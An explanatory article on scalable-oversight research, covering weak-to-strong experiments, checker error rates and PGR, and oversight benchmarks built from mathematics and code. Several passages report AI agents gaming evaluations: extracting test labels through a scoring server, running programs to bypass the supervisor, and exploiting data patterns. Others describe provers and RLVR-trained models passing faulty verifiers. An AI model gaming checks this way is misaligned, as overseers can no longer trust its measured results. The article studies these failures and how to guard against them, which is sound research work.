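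Running a machine can show that it stops, but ordinarily no amount of running can show that it never will. Zhang and colleagues get around this with the busy beaver number BB(*N*), the largest number of steps that any machine with *N* states takes before stopping. For four states it is 107, so a four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will run forever. Simulating each machine for BB(*N*) + 1 steps gives them both yes and no answers, but only for sizes at which mathematicians have established the busy beaver number. They stop at four states, which already allows an enormous number of machines. (They put it at 4,294,967,296, but their definition gives 20⁸, or 25.6 billion.)

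These questions are within human ability, since a patient person could follow 107 steps by hand. Writing the proof is the difficult part. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, the best model in a 2025 test, solved 57.5% of the problems when given 16 attempts at each.

Their other family consists of equations that mix arithmetic with operations on individual bits, such as

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2\,(x \wedge y).$$

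⊕ gives a 1 wherever the bits of *x* and *y* differ, and ∧ gives a 1 wherever both bits are 1. For 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, *x* ⊕ *y* is 2 and *x* ∧ *y* is 1, so the right-hand side is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. To make harder examples, Zhang and colleagues start from a long expression that always equals zero and move some of its terms to the other side of the equation. Every equation they produce is therefore true, so a supervisor can again score perfectly by approving everything. An experimenter could easily add false equations, for example by changing the 2 in the equation above to a 3, which makes the right-hand side 5 instead of 4.

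The same DeepSeek model proved 12% of these equations. Zhang and colleagues had banned `bv_decide`, a Lean tactic that hands such problems to an automatic solver, because they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning. The ban makes the task hard for a prover, but conventional software that isn't subject to the ban can settle the same equations, so they are beyond a supervisor's ability only if the experimenter withholds that software.

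Programs provide a more varied supply. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, have language models write short programs and challenge one another to predict the output. The correct answer comes from running the code in a sandbox, so the model that sets a question doesn't need to know it. (Game engines can similarly score moves that no human player could judge.)

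A SKATE game has 50 rounds. In each round, every model tries to set one question, and all the models answer every question, including their own. A question's program counts only if it runs without error and differs enough from those the same model set earlier. The setter must also supply nine wrong answers. The software repeatedly shows each model the correct answer with three of the wrong ones, in varying order, until the estimate of how often that model is right is stable. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses and of any preference for a position in the list.

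Gould and colleagues tested six models and found that weaker ones could consistently rank stronger ones. In four-model games, they varied how much the models writing the questions knew about earlier rounds, from nothing to the full record. The ranking barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Claude 3 Haiku last each time. They also found that models tend to write questions that suit their own strengths, so the choice of question writers can influence the results.

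SKATE tests whether a weak model can find out which of several systems is stronger, and it checks their answers by running programs. An oversight experiment would hide the execution results and ask the weak model to judge the answers itself. The programs would suit this, because someone without a computer cannot follow a calculation of a million steps. The main restriction is that each program has to finish. Gould and colleagues note that theorem proving poses the opposite difficulty for a question-setter, since a checker can easily verify a proof but cannot automatically produce the right answer in advance.

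### Worlds with a built-in truth

A factoring question gives debaters little to argue about. Researchers developing an approach they call *synthetic scalable oversight* want both known answers and a network of arguments that can grow to any size. They build an abstract model of a field of inquiry, decide what is true in it, and train very small agents to work there under different rules. They argue that experiments on questions with known answers can't show how an oversight method behaves on much larger problems, and that mathematical guarantees for debate rest on assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

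So far, they have built such a world for mathematics. Each theorem is a point in a random network, and whether it is true is fixed at the start and hidden from the agents. The links represent how much a proof of one theorem would help prove another. An agent can attempt a proof, propose a new theorem, or estimate whether a theorem is true, and it can publish its results or keep them private. The agents do no actual mathematics, because the software uses the links to decide whether an attempted proof succeeds.

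The neural networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, so dozens of training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors. This speed let the researchers search through about 4,000 ways of rewarding the agents. Agents proved the chosen target theorems faster under the best one than under any of three hand-made schemes: a shared reward for each target, a prediction market, and a reward for proving anything.

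This finding is about cooperation among provers and does not involve a weak supervisor judging a stronger system. The researchers also propose simulations of debate and of research teams that must decide which experiments to run, but they have no results for either. They have not yet paired the trained agents with real language models, which they consider the ultimate test of whether a simulated world is accurate. For debate, they want to see whether a simulation ranks different rules in the same order as experiments in ordinary language do, on questions with known answers. Until someone shows that it does, a ranking from the simulation is weak evidence about real debates.

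The researchers say the hardest part is making the random networks realistic. Mathlib, a natural model for them, contains only theorems that somebody thought worth keeping. A network based on it alone would lack the many pointless theorems that people would prove if they were rewarded for proving anything at all, so such a reward would look better than it should.

Their proposed model of debate also favors the judge, because it defines the correct answer as whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every possible argument. The simulation would detect a debate that went wrong because the judge saw too few arguments. But if the judge has a prejudice that no argument could shift, the simulation counts the prejudiced answer as correct.

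## How is such an experiment set up, and what do the checker's errors do to the result?

Once an experimenter has problems and a checker for them, the rest of the design can follow the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, with the checker supplying the correct labels. Suppose the models have to judge whether Python programs are correct, and the checker is a large test suite. The steps are as follows:

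1. Choose problems that the checker can settle, and divide them into three sets with no overlap: one to train the supervisor, one for the supervisor to label, and one for the final test.
2. Build the weak supervisor, usually by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels for its training set.
3. Have the supervisor label its second set of problems without running any code.
4. Train the student, a much stronger model, on those labels.
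5. Train another copy of the strong model on the same problems, with the checker's verdicts as labels. This copy supplies the strong ceiling.
6. Give all three models the test set, score their answers with the held-out verifier, and calculate PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student has closed.

Researchers have to choose the supervisor and student models to suit each other. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, because they wanted a supervisor that did better than chance, a much more capable student, and training runs of under two hours. Lang and colleagues used up to 20,000 examples per task, half to train the supervisor and half for it to label. They recorded its labels as probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct, so the student's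 training data included how confident the supervisor was.

The ceiling model should get the same training as the student except for the labels. When Burns and colleagues gave a student extra training on unlabelled conversations, they gave it to the ceiling model too, because the extra training improved both. If only the student had received it, some of the benefit would have looked like better supervision.

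Experimenters also have to keep the verifier's scores out of decisions about the student's training. Burns and colleagues found that students began to copy their supervisor's mistakes before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment improved the results significantly, but finding that moment took correct labels, so the team calls this "cheating". Strictly, the supervisor shouldn't learn from the held-out verifier either, because it could pass the verifier's mistakes on to the student. The supervisor's training labels can come from easier problems that people have already solved.

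### Judging a solution or producing one

In the example above, the models judge programs that somebody else wrote. Burns and colleagues used this design for 22 language datasets, which they converted to yes/no questions. To convert multiple-choice questions, Lang and colleagues paired each question with one of its options and asked whether that option was correct. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong options so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the more common answer.

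In a judging experiment, the checker runs once on a fixed collection of solutions. Its mistakes become wrong entries in the answer key, and experts can look for them before training starts. Because the solutions are fixed, no model in the experiment can write one that exploits a loophole in the checker. The main danger is that a model learns to recognise correct solutions by an irrelevant feature. Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't just label the hard ones "incorrect". They also collected programs from many language models, to make one model's style less useful as a clue.

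Having the student judge programs shows whether it has inherited its supervisor's misconceptions, such as trusting any program with tidy comments. This test doesn't show what the student would write to get a careless supervisor's approval.

To find that out, the student has to produce solutions. Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles. The supervisor labelled each puzzle with the move it would have played, and the student learned from those labels to predict the best move. Alternatively, the supervisor can grade the student's own attempts, and training can reinforce those it approves. The student may then learn to write programs that look right to the supervisor but are wrong, and researchers can count these with the held-out verifier. This setup is closer to what worries people about advanced models.

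But a checker that scores new solutions has to handle answers nobody could inspect in advance. A student model may write a solution with a bug that the tests miss, or a correct solution in a form that the tests reject. Because each model writes its own solutions, the checker may also be more accurate on one model's work than on another's.

### What the errors do to PGR

Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are truly right. The checker accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers (the false-pass rate) and rejects a share *g* of the right ones (the false-fail rate). The measured success rate is therefore

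$$m = a(1-g) + (1-a)f = f + a(1-f-g).$$

This is a standard result about imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method of solving it for *a* to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for the rewards a faulty checker gives during training.

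If *f* and *g* are the same for all three models, the errors change every score but not PGR. Write *w*, *s* and *c* for the true success rates of the supervisor, student and ceiling. Then

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{(1-f-g)(s-w)}{(1-f-g)(c-w)} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

The added *f* disappears when one score is subtracted from another, and the factor 1 − *f* − *g* cancels. (This requires *f* + *g* to be less than 1. At exactly 1, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and all three scores are the same.)

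Suppose the true rates are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, so the true PGR is 0.50. The table shows the effect of a checker with *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.05, and then the effect of one model having a different error rate from the others.

| Checker | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Same errors for all three | 0.61 | 0.7375 | 0.865 | 0.50 |
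| Student's *f* rises to 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.7875 | 0.865 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling's *f* rises to 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.7375 | 0.885 | 0.46 |
| Supervisor's *f* falls to 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.7375 | 0.865 | 0.54 |
| Student's *g* rises to 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.625 | 0.865 | 0.06 |

The same increase in *f* raises the student's score more than the ceiling's because the student has more wrong answers for the checker to accept. Raising *f* by 0.20 adds 0.05 to the student's score, since a quarter of its answers are wrong, while it adds 0.02 to the ceiling's score, since a tenth of its answers are wrong.

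False fails can distort the result even more, because they affect right answers, and a strong model gives many of those. In the last row, the student has really closed half of the gap but seems to have closed almost none of it. This could happen if the tests require a particular function name or output format. The ceiling model has learned these requirements by training on the checker's verdicts, while the student has had no chance to learn them.

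The formula also covers judging experiments. When the answer key is wrong on an item, a right judgement counts as wrong and vice versa. If the key is wrong on 5% of the test items, and a model is equally likely to err on those items and the rest, *f* and *g* are both 0.05. The ceiling may break this condition. If the tests never include an empty list, the ceiling learns from their results that programs which crash on empty lists are "correct". It then agrees with the key on items where the key is wrong, which raises its *f* and lowers its *g*.

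### Why the error rates are rarely equal

Cai and colleagues assume that the chance of a checker error doesn't depend on the question or the answer, but they acknowledge that this often fails in practice because some kinds of wrong answer are much more likely to pass than others. They cite a finding that language models used as checkers accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began by announcing a step-by-step solution. A model that tends to write such openings will have a higher *f* than one that doesn't.

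Models can differ in this way just because one is more capable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, report a strong correlation between models' accuracy on two programming benchmarks and their false-positive rates. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong answers are more likely to pass a fixed check. That is plausible, since a good programmer's bugs tend to be subtler than those of a poor one, whose program may fail on the first input. The supervisor would then have a lower *f* than the other two models, as in the table's fifth row.

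Training on the checker's verdicts can widen the difference. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives counts that allow a rough estimate of *f* for the prover that learned to cheat in Lean. If the stricter check its developers added later is always right, the original checks accepted 713 of the cheating model's 738 invalid proofs, so *f* was about 0.97. For the version trained on the repaired reward, the original checks accepted 203 of 525 invalid proofs, so *f* was about 0.39.

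*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar effect without any tampering. The models had to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some instead listed the right answer for each example, which passed because the checker tested only whether the submission gave the right answers for those examples. This shortcut appeared only in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. In controlled training runs, training against the simple checker produced the shortcut, and training against a checker based on isomorphic tasks, which have the same logical structure, eliminated it.

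*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of how much of this cheating comes from training. In one, RLVR tolerates a checker that is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any cheating was already present in the base model. In the other, training amplifies the cheating. The paper's experiments keep the false-pass rate fixed and vary how many questions share the same wrong but accepted answer. It concludes that this sharing can suppress or amplify cheating. Both accounts are a problem for PGR. If cheating comes from the base model, the student and ceiling share a tendency to cheat that the smaller supervisor may lack. If it comes from training on the checker's verdicts, the ceiling is the model most likely to acquire it.

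Training on a lenient checker can also make the ceiling model worse at the real task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) deliberately damaged an exact checker in seven ways and trained models on the results. Training on one over-lenient version produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. If this lowered the true success rate of the ceiling in the example from 0.90 to 0.85, PGR would be 0.15/0.25, or 0.60, even if a perfect checker did the final scoring.

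The student never sees the verdicts, but it may have learned tricks before the experiment, as DeepSeek's Lean prover apparently had. Its supervisor may also share the checker's weakness. If both miss failures on unusual inputs, training the student to satisfy the supervisor will make its mistakes harder for the checker to catch. PGR would then be too high, as in the table's third row, and the supervision would look better than it is.

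### Correcting the scores

If the experimenter knows a model's error rates, solving the equation for *a* recovers its true success rate:

$$a = \frac{m-f}{1-f-g}.$$

For the student with *f* = 0.30, this gives (0.7875 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.75, the right answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the checker's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correctness is already known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same estimates can be used for every model only if those rates don't vary between models, which is the assumption in doubt here. With the other models' *f* of 0.10, the formula would give the student 0.81. Each of the three models therefore needs its own calibration set.

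Correcting the scores can't restore the precision that the checker's errors remove. A checker with *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.05 shrinks every difference between models to 85% of its true size, while random variation in the scores stays about as large. The next table gives the approximate 95% confidence interval for a PGR of 0.50 in the example, assuming the checker has the same error rates on all three models and their results are independent.

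| Checker | Interval with 1,000 test problems | Problems needed to match a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.39 to 0.61 | 1,000 |
| *f* = 0.10, *g* = 0.05 | 0.37 to 0.63 | about 1,450 |
| *f* = 0.30, *g* = 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.74 | about 4,800 |

These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test problems. They should be even wider if the error rates are estimated from a small calibration set, or if repeating the training would give a different student. Adding more problems narrows the intervals but doesn't remove the bias from unequal error rates.

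### Safeguards, and what gets past them

Since the ceiling has trained on one checker's verdicts, a different one should do the final scoring. Suppose two checkers each have *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.05, and an answer counts only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, *f* falls to 0.01, but *g* almost doubles. The errors may not be independent, though, since two test suites can omit the same unusual input, and a second Lean kernel will also accept a proof of a mistranslated theorem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding language-model judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges have the same blind spots.

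The experimenter can also search the checker for loopholes before training anything on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes doing this by fuzzing, or automatically generating many unusual inputs to look for failures. Among other flaws, it targets checkers that treat printed output as evidence that a program works. Fuzzing finds only the kinds of loophole its designers thought to look for, and a student or ceiling model may find others.

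Audits can catch some of these. Experts examine a random sample of each model's accepted answers and estimate how many are wrong. Subtracting the false passes leaves a score of *a*(1 − *g*), so PGR is correct again if *g* is the same for all three models. To check that, the experts also need to sample rejected answers. During training, Cai and colleagues similarly send a random sample of rejected answers to a second, model-based checker. They cite a study in which more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based mathematics checker were correct.

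*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that training records can't reveal cheating without some other source of information about correctness. The records show which answers the checker accepted, but they would look the same whether all of those answers were right or many were wrong. Knowing the model's internal calculations doesn't help. The reward can also rise while the share of cheating grows.

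When a task is beyond human competence, auditors are seriously limited in the errors they can find. They may be able to spot an added axiom or a program that stores the expected outputs, but not a subtle error in an argument they can't follow. Small samples can also miss rare errors. If auditors examine 100 accepted answers and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of all accepted answers could still be wrong.

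Someone developing a training method can work out the test answers from the final score. On a yes/no test, a developer who changes one prediction and sees the score rise has learned the correct label for that item. With 1,000 items and exact scores, 1,001 submissions are enough to learn every label. Limiting submissions slows this down, but Wen and colleagues, who had AI agents develop the methods, found that only a very strict limit, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work, suppressed it. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

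Even when the score is used honestly, picking the highest-scoring method overstates how good that method is. If chance makes PGR vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 equally good methods will on average look about 0.09 better than it is. Testing the chosen method once on fresh problems avoids this bias. Wen and colleagues developed their methods on a dataset of chat preferences and kept mathematics and coding datasets for the final test. New problems also reduce the chance that a model saw the answers in its original training data. Burns and colleagues list such exposure as a possible reason their own results were too optimistic.

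Testing on fresh problems doesn't expose a shortcut that also works on those problems. Wen and colleagues also used test sets that differed from the training data, such as harder programming problems, and some methods that relied on patterns in the data still did well. Fresh problems from a generator of planted problems have the same weakness, because if the generator leaves a clue in one problem, it will probably leave it in all of them. The checker's faults also carry over to any new problem it scores.

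Finally, whoever designs the method should have no way to run the checker or anything equivalent. Hiding the correct labels isn't enough. Wen and colleagues removed them from the agents' working environment and did the scoring on a remote server, but on the coding task an agent could still write its own tests, run the programs and skip the supervisor. This is awkward to prevent because designing a training method normally involves running code. One solution is for the designer to submit the method to a separate system that applies it to programs the designer never sees.

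Even if the programs cannot be run, a designer can still exploit patterns in the data, such as the most common answer tending to be right, and a capable model can reason through what a short program does. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) therefore calls for people to inspect the methods as well as the results. An inspector will easily notice a method that runs the programs it is supposed to judge, but may miss a shortcut hidden in how it weights thousands of training examples.

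## What have mathematics and code shown about students trained by weaker supervisors?

Burns and colleagues started this line of research at OpenAI in late 2023. They reasoned that a strong model may already be able to do a task after its initial training on large amounts of text, so a weak supervisor only has to bring out that ability rather than teach it. But the model may also learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes.

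They tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. When students simply trained on the weak labels, the results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Typically about 0.5 for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size |
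| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

These tasks were all within human ability and were difficult only for the small supervisors. People had written the answers to the language questions and stated the preferences, and chess players solve such puzzles for practice.

With the same supervisor, larger students closed a smaller share of the gap on chess than smaller students did. That is discouraging if the aim is for people to supervise models far more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues got better chess results by bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises the next.

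On the language tasks, they had more success with a change to the training target. Let *p* be the supervisor's probability that an answer is correct, and let *q* be 1 if the student itself leans towards "correct" and 0 if it doesn't. The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, q,$$

where α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student thinks it is correct, the target is 0.65, so the student keeps its own opinion. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

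The method works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. When Lang and colleagues tried it on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student performed worse than its supervisor. The same happened with two of the other recipes they compared. With a better supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the method raised PGR on BoolQ from 0.18 to 0.33.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

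People can often label easy problems reliably even when they can't label hard ones. Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalization therefore train a model on correct answers to easy problems and test it on hard ones. The model doesn't train on any unreliable labels.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted existing question sets by measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. For example, they counted a mathematics word problem as easy if it took two or three steps and as hard if it took six or more. They gave a model with 70 billion parameters a few easy examples and compared its score on hard questions with its score after hard examples and after none:

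$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}.$$

This was usually between 70% and 100%. Mathematics word problems were an exception after fine-tuning, as easy examples helped less on the hard ones. The figure was also lower when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was wider. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

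Eight or ten easy examples can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge it already had. That fits the explanation Burns and colleagues gave for their own results. But the test questions were public, so Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the answers in training. They also acknowledge that they could only use questions people had labelled reliably, and that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

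Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, but trained with solutions only for levels 1 to 3. Because judging a solution is often easier than finding one, they trained an evaluator as well as a model that writes solutions. The evaluator learned from the easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was right, and then scored attempts at problems from levels 4 and 5.

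Using the evaluator's scores as rewards, Sun and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 test problems from 28.8% to 34.0%. The best earlier model of its kind, trained on all five difficulty levels, had reached 33.0%. However, the accuracies for each level imply that only 3 of the 26 additional problems it solved were hard (levels 4 and 5). Accuracy on those levels rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. They also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems influenced the result.

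The evidence from voting is stronger. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. This consistently beat a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% with weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% with a simple majority vote over 256.

A similar test used programming problems from a collection called APPS. The evaluator trained only on introductory problems, then picked the best of 16 programs for each harder problem without running any of them. Test cases withheld from the evaluator determined whether a program was correct. With a 34-billion-parameter model, picking from 16 programs instead of generating just one raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition-level problems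 solved from zero to three out of 100.

Sun and colleagues mention the Millennium Prize Problems as the kind of challenge they have in mind. However, people had already solved all the problems they tested on, and they had only left the solutions to the hard ones out of the training data.

### Agents that invent training methods

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an attempt to automate the search for better weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The models had to decide which of two chat replies was better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a program was correct.

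Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, each in its own sandbox, sharing their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, costing about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Starting each agent in a different direction, such as reweighting the training data, helped. According to Anthropic, agents without these different starting points soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

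Most of the successful methods combined the supervisor's labels with the student's own opinion. One, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be right on each example and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and the method estimates that it is right on 60% of similar examples. The student, before any training, gives A only a 20% chance of being the better reply. The combined probability for A is

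$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.27,$$

so the student trains on a label that favours B, contrary to its supervisor. The method then updates its estimates using the trained student's predictions and repeats the process.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples on which this pattern agrees with the supervisor. It also rewards the student for preferring the same reply when the two replies appear in the opposite order.

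The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, used for choosing methods as well as scoring them. The correct labels for the chat task also come largely from people's preferences, which no program can check, so the mathematics and coding tasks provide better evidence. The agents' best chat method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers kept both methods fixed but allowed their settings to be tuned for each new task, so even these results may be slightly optimistic.

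The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and another set of chat preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the Bayesian method, which scored well below the best one on the original task. They think it failed because they had asked the model for a one-word choice between A and B, and its answers showed too weak a preference to correct the supervisor's labels. A better way of asking might work, but nobody has yet shown that the agents' discoveries help with a large model.

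All these tasks were within human ability. The mathematics tests included problems from AIME, an American competition for secondary school students, and the programming problems came from existing collections with known solutions. The problems were hard only for the half-billion-parameter supervisor, which did somewhat better than chance on them.

### Getting the labels without the supervisor

Wen and colleagues used mathematics and code only for testing because the agents kept finding ways to solve those tasks without learning from the supervisor or drawing on what the student knew.

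Some of the shortcuts exploited patterns in the data. In mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student accept that answer and ignored the supervisor. In coding, the programs came from many language models. An agent grouped them by the model that had probably written them and worked out which models were right more often.

Agents also ran the programs on tests of their own and used the scoring server to extract the correct labels for the five test items they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

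Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts, and when the team tried to block them, the agents found others.

Testing on different data did not expose the methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data, probably because the harder test problems contained the same patterns. For example, when several models attempt an AIME problem, their wrong answers tend to differ while their correct answers agree, so the most common answer is still a good guess.

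Such agreement is evidence of the truth, and someone who only wanted correct answers would be right to use it. But PGR is supposed to measure what a student gains from weak supervision, and it rises the same way wherever the student's labels come from. A simple check would be to replace the supervisor's labels with coin flips and rerun the method. If PGR hardly fell, the supervisor was contributing little.

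Cheating is a particular difficulty for machine-checkable tasks. Experimenters choose these tasks because a program can determine the right answer, but a capable agent may be able to write a similar program. Labels for chat preferences are less trustworthy, but Wen and colleagues found the chat preference task harder to cheat on, so they used it for development.

### Choosing which weak answers to trust

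An experimenter can try to discard the supervisor's wrong labels instead of blending its labels with the student's opinion. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations as it finishes an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. They trained this filter on problems from MATH, for which they had the correct answers, and applied it to the supervisor's answers to problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection. The student then attempted the problems whose answers the filter rated most likely to be right, and was rewarded whenever its answer matched the supervisor's. They tested the student on AIME problems.

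The supervisor had 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 4 billion and 8 billion. The table gives their accuracy on AIME, in per cent:

| | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Student before this training | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Trained on unfiltered weak answers | 19.6 | 26.0 |
| Trained on filtered weak answers | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| Trained on correct answers | 22.9 | 27.4 |

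Counting two further pairs of models, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that students trained on filtered answers recovered 89% to 92% of the possible improvement, while those trained on unfiltered answers recovered 72% to 85%. Like Hase and colleagues, they measure improvement from the student's score before this training. PGR starts from the supervisor's score instead, which gives 0.95 and 0.97 for the two students in the table. But measured that way, the larger student had already closed 63% of the gap before this training. When a supervisor is this weak, a high PGR may mostly reflect how good the student was to begin with.

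The filter added 2.4 points for the smaller student and only 0.6 for the larger. Unfiltered answers were surprisingly useful, given that the supervisor was weak and almost a third of even the filtered answers were wrong. *SwS* (2025) suggests that this is because a student rarely arrives at the same wrong answer as its teacher. If the teacher's answer is 212 and the correct answer is 304, the student's attempts are unlikely to earn any reward, so the problem teaches it little but does little harm. A wrong label on a yes/no question is more damaging, because a student can easily learn to give the wrong answer. Good results on problems with numerical answers may therefore not carry over to tasks in which the student judges whether a solution is correct.

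*SwS* has a model generate new problems in areas where the student is weak, gets the answers from a teacher that is generally worse than the student, and removes problems on which the two consistently disagree. The student still improved. However, the filter also removes any problem the teacher gets right and the student always gets wrong, and these are the problems from which the student could learn most.

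Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested their filter on chess puzzles, where some students did better than those trained on correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on filtered moves from a supervisor that solved 6.9%. A student trained on the same number of correct moves solved 39.9%, so PGR was 1.13.

A further test suggests that PGR exceeded 1 almost entirely because of the filter's choice of puzzles, not because the supervisor's labels were better than correct ones. When the team kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the correct ones, the student solved 43.6%. If the ceiling model had also trained on the selected puzzles, PGR would have been about 1.01. The answer key also had faults. It lists a single best move for each puzzle, and the chess program Stockfish often rated the supervisor's "wrong" move above the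 listed one.

The results were weaker with another family of models, OLMo 2. A 13-billion-parameter student solved 41.5% of the puzzles after training under the weaker supervisor, compared with 54.5% after training on correct moves. The supervisor solved 28.5%, so PGR was only 0.50. The reported recovery of 76% is higher because it is measured from the student's score before training, which was zero.

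Like the other experiments, these used problems that people can solve. The weakest supervisor solved only about one in 23 of the AIME problems, but secondary school students solve such problems every year. The filter also needs correct labels for similar problems. It worked when the team trained it on one mathematics collection and applied it to another, but it was less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

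### The missing experiment in formal proof

There seems to be no published weak-to-strong experiment in formal theorem proving, although Lean would make a better hidden scorer than an answer key or a test suite. Developers of provers have had little reason to run one, because Lean can check every proof attempt and they train on those results instead of a weaker model's labels.

The closest work is *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a model to find mistakes in competition proofs written in ordinary language. It matches the steps of each proof to commands in Lean and uses Lean's results to label the steps. A step can fail in Lean because either the mathematics or the translation is wrong, so the method tries to distinguish the two. The trained model is never given a formal proof. Lean is a very accurate supervisor, so the work doesn't test weak supervision.

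An experimenter could turn this into such a test by having a weak model label the steps for the student and reserving Lean's verdicts for the ceiling model and the final scoring. Because the proofs are in ordinary language, neither the supervisor nor the student could check a step just by running Lean on the text.

An experiment with competition proofs would still be within human ability. A later version could use steps from machine-written proofs that no person has read, after someone had put them into ordinary language and added some false steps. None of the weak-to-strong experiments described here used problems beyond every human. Their problems were either too hard for the weak model or had answers that people withheld.

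## What have mathematics and code shown about judges, critics and debate?

Weak-to-strong experiments measure what a student learns from a poor supervisor, while a second line of research measures how accurate the supervisor is. A judge, who may be a person or a small model, reads an answer and accepts or rejects it without seeing the checker's verdict. The experimenter compares the judge's decision with that verdict, then repeats the test with help for the judge, such as a list of suspected bugs or a debate between two models, to see whether the judge becomes more accurate.

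A judge who accepts everything can still score well, so researchers also count how many of the wrong answers the judge accepts. This matters most if the judge's verdicts will be used to train a model, because training then rewards every wrong answer the judge accepted. The main experiments date from 2024 and used models much weaker than today's.

### Programs that win approval without working better

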